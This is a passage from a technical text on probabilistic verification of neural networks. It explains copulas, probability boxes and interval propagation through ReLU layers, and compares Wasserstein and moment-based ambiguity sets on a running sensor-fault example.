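Suppose x in the running example is the sum of two errors, x₁ and x₂, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. If they are independent, x follows N(0,1) and v = 0.00135. However the errors depend on each other, their sum can reach 3 only if at least one of them reaches 1.5, which has probability at most 2 × 0.017 = 0.034. One form of dependence reaches this limit by pairing, within the top 3.4% of each error, the largest values of x₁ with the smallest values of x₂. Assuming independence without evidence could therefore understate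 the risk by a factor of 25.

A copula describes dependence separately from the marginals. For two inputs, C(u₁, u₂) is the probability that the first is below its quantile at level u₁ and the second is below its quantile at level u₂. Independence means C(u₁, u₂) = u₁u₂. The probability that both inputs exceed these quantiles is

1 − u₁ − u₂ + C(u₁, u₂).

At u₁ = u₂ = 0.95, C can be anything from 0.90 to 0.95, so the probability that both inputs exceed the limit can be anything from 0 to 0.05. An imprecise copula is a pair of functions that bound C from below and above. For example, if an analyst can justify C(0.95, 0.95) ≤ 0.91, that probability is at most 0.01.

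Probability boxes, the pairs of curves described earlier, do the same for the marginals. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* combines the two as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into intervals, and bound the probability of each interval using the probability box.
2. Use the imprecise copula to bound the probability of every combination of intervals.
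3. Compute the interval in which each neuron's weighted sum lies for every combination.
4. Apply ReLU to these intervals, and merge all those that include zero or negative values before the ReLU.
5. Record which combinations lead to which intervals, and use this to bound the dependence between the neurons of the new layer.

The last step keeps the information that the characteristic-function method discards, but it also makes the computation grow quickly. With five inputs and ten intervals each, every neuron in the next layer can have 100,000 intervals, one for each combination. For a layer of 50 neurons, the joint grid would have up to 10²⁵⁰ cells. According to the paper, a practical version will probably need to merge intervals carefully, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them looser.

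Chwiałkowski and colleagues instead sample from probability boxes and run the samples through the network. They prove error bounds that hold when the samples cover the boxes densely enough, and they test the method on ACAS Xu. The method can also partially check how loose the guaranteed bounds from interval methods are.

### Choosing the set

The next table compares sets of input distributions for the running example. Each set is just large enough to include a sensor offset of up to 0.5 in either direction. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the square root of the smallest possible average squared movement needed to turn one into the other.

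| Ambiguity set | Highest v |
|---|---|
| Normal with variance 1 and mean between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0062 |
| Probability box between the two most extreme of these normal distributions | 0.0062 |
| ∞-Wasserstein distance of at most 0.5 from N(0,1) | 0.0062 |
| 2-Wasserstein distance of at most 0.5 from N(0,1) | 0.12 |
| Any shape with variance 1 and mean between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance of at most 0.5 from N(0,1) | 0.28 |

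The weakest bound is 45 times the strongest. An offset moves every input by the same small amount, but the 1-Wasserstein ball also contains distributions in which most inputs stay where they are and a few move a long way. Limiting the largest movement excludes those distributions.

The ranking would be reversed if the sensor returned the value 100 once in 10,000 readings and was otherwise accurate. The 1-Wasserstein distance from N(0,1) would be 0.01 and the guaranteed bound 0.018. The ∞-Wasserstein distance would be about 96, and a ball of that radius allows v = 1. A set of mixtures suits this fault best. If a share η of the inputs can be anything and the rest follow P, the highest v is (1 − η)v(P) + η, which is 0.00145 here. An upper bound on v for P alone is enough to give an upper bound for the whole set.

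Moments estimated from data can be unreliable. The same fault doubles the variance of the input, from 1 to 2, yet a sample of 1,000 readings has a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. A problem with many inputs also has many moments to estimate. The covariance matrix in Kishida's digits experiment has 2,080 different entries, and the dataset contains only about 180 images of each digit. Kishida recommends choosing ε with this uncertainty in mind and checking the CVaR on data not used for the certificate. That check can reveal poor estimates, but not a change in conditions after the data were collected.

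The ambiguity sets that match the suspected fault give a bound of 0.0062, which is below the risk level of 0.01. The 1-Wasserstein ball in the table gives 0.28, which supports the common objection that a set wide enough to be credible gives a useless bound. This objection is strongest when nobody can say what kind of error to expect. An analyst can then compute the largest radius at which the network still meets the risk level. For p = 0.01 in the running example, this radius is 0.67 in ∞-Wasserstein distance and 0.0037 in 1-Wasserstein distance. The network therefore meets the risk level under any error that moves each reading by at most two thirds of a standard deviation. For errors that move a few readings a long way and leave most unchanged, the guarantee holds only up to an average movement of 0.0037. Engineers who know the sensor can judge whether larger errors are plausible.
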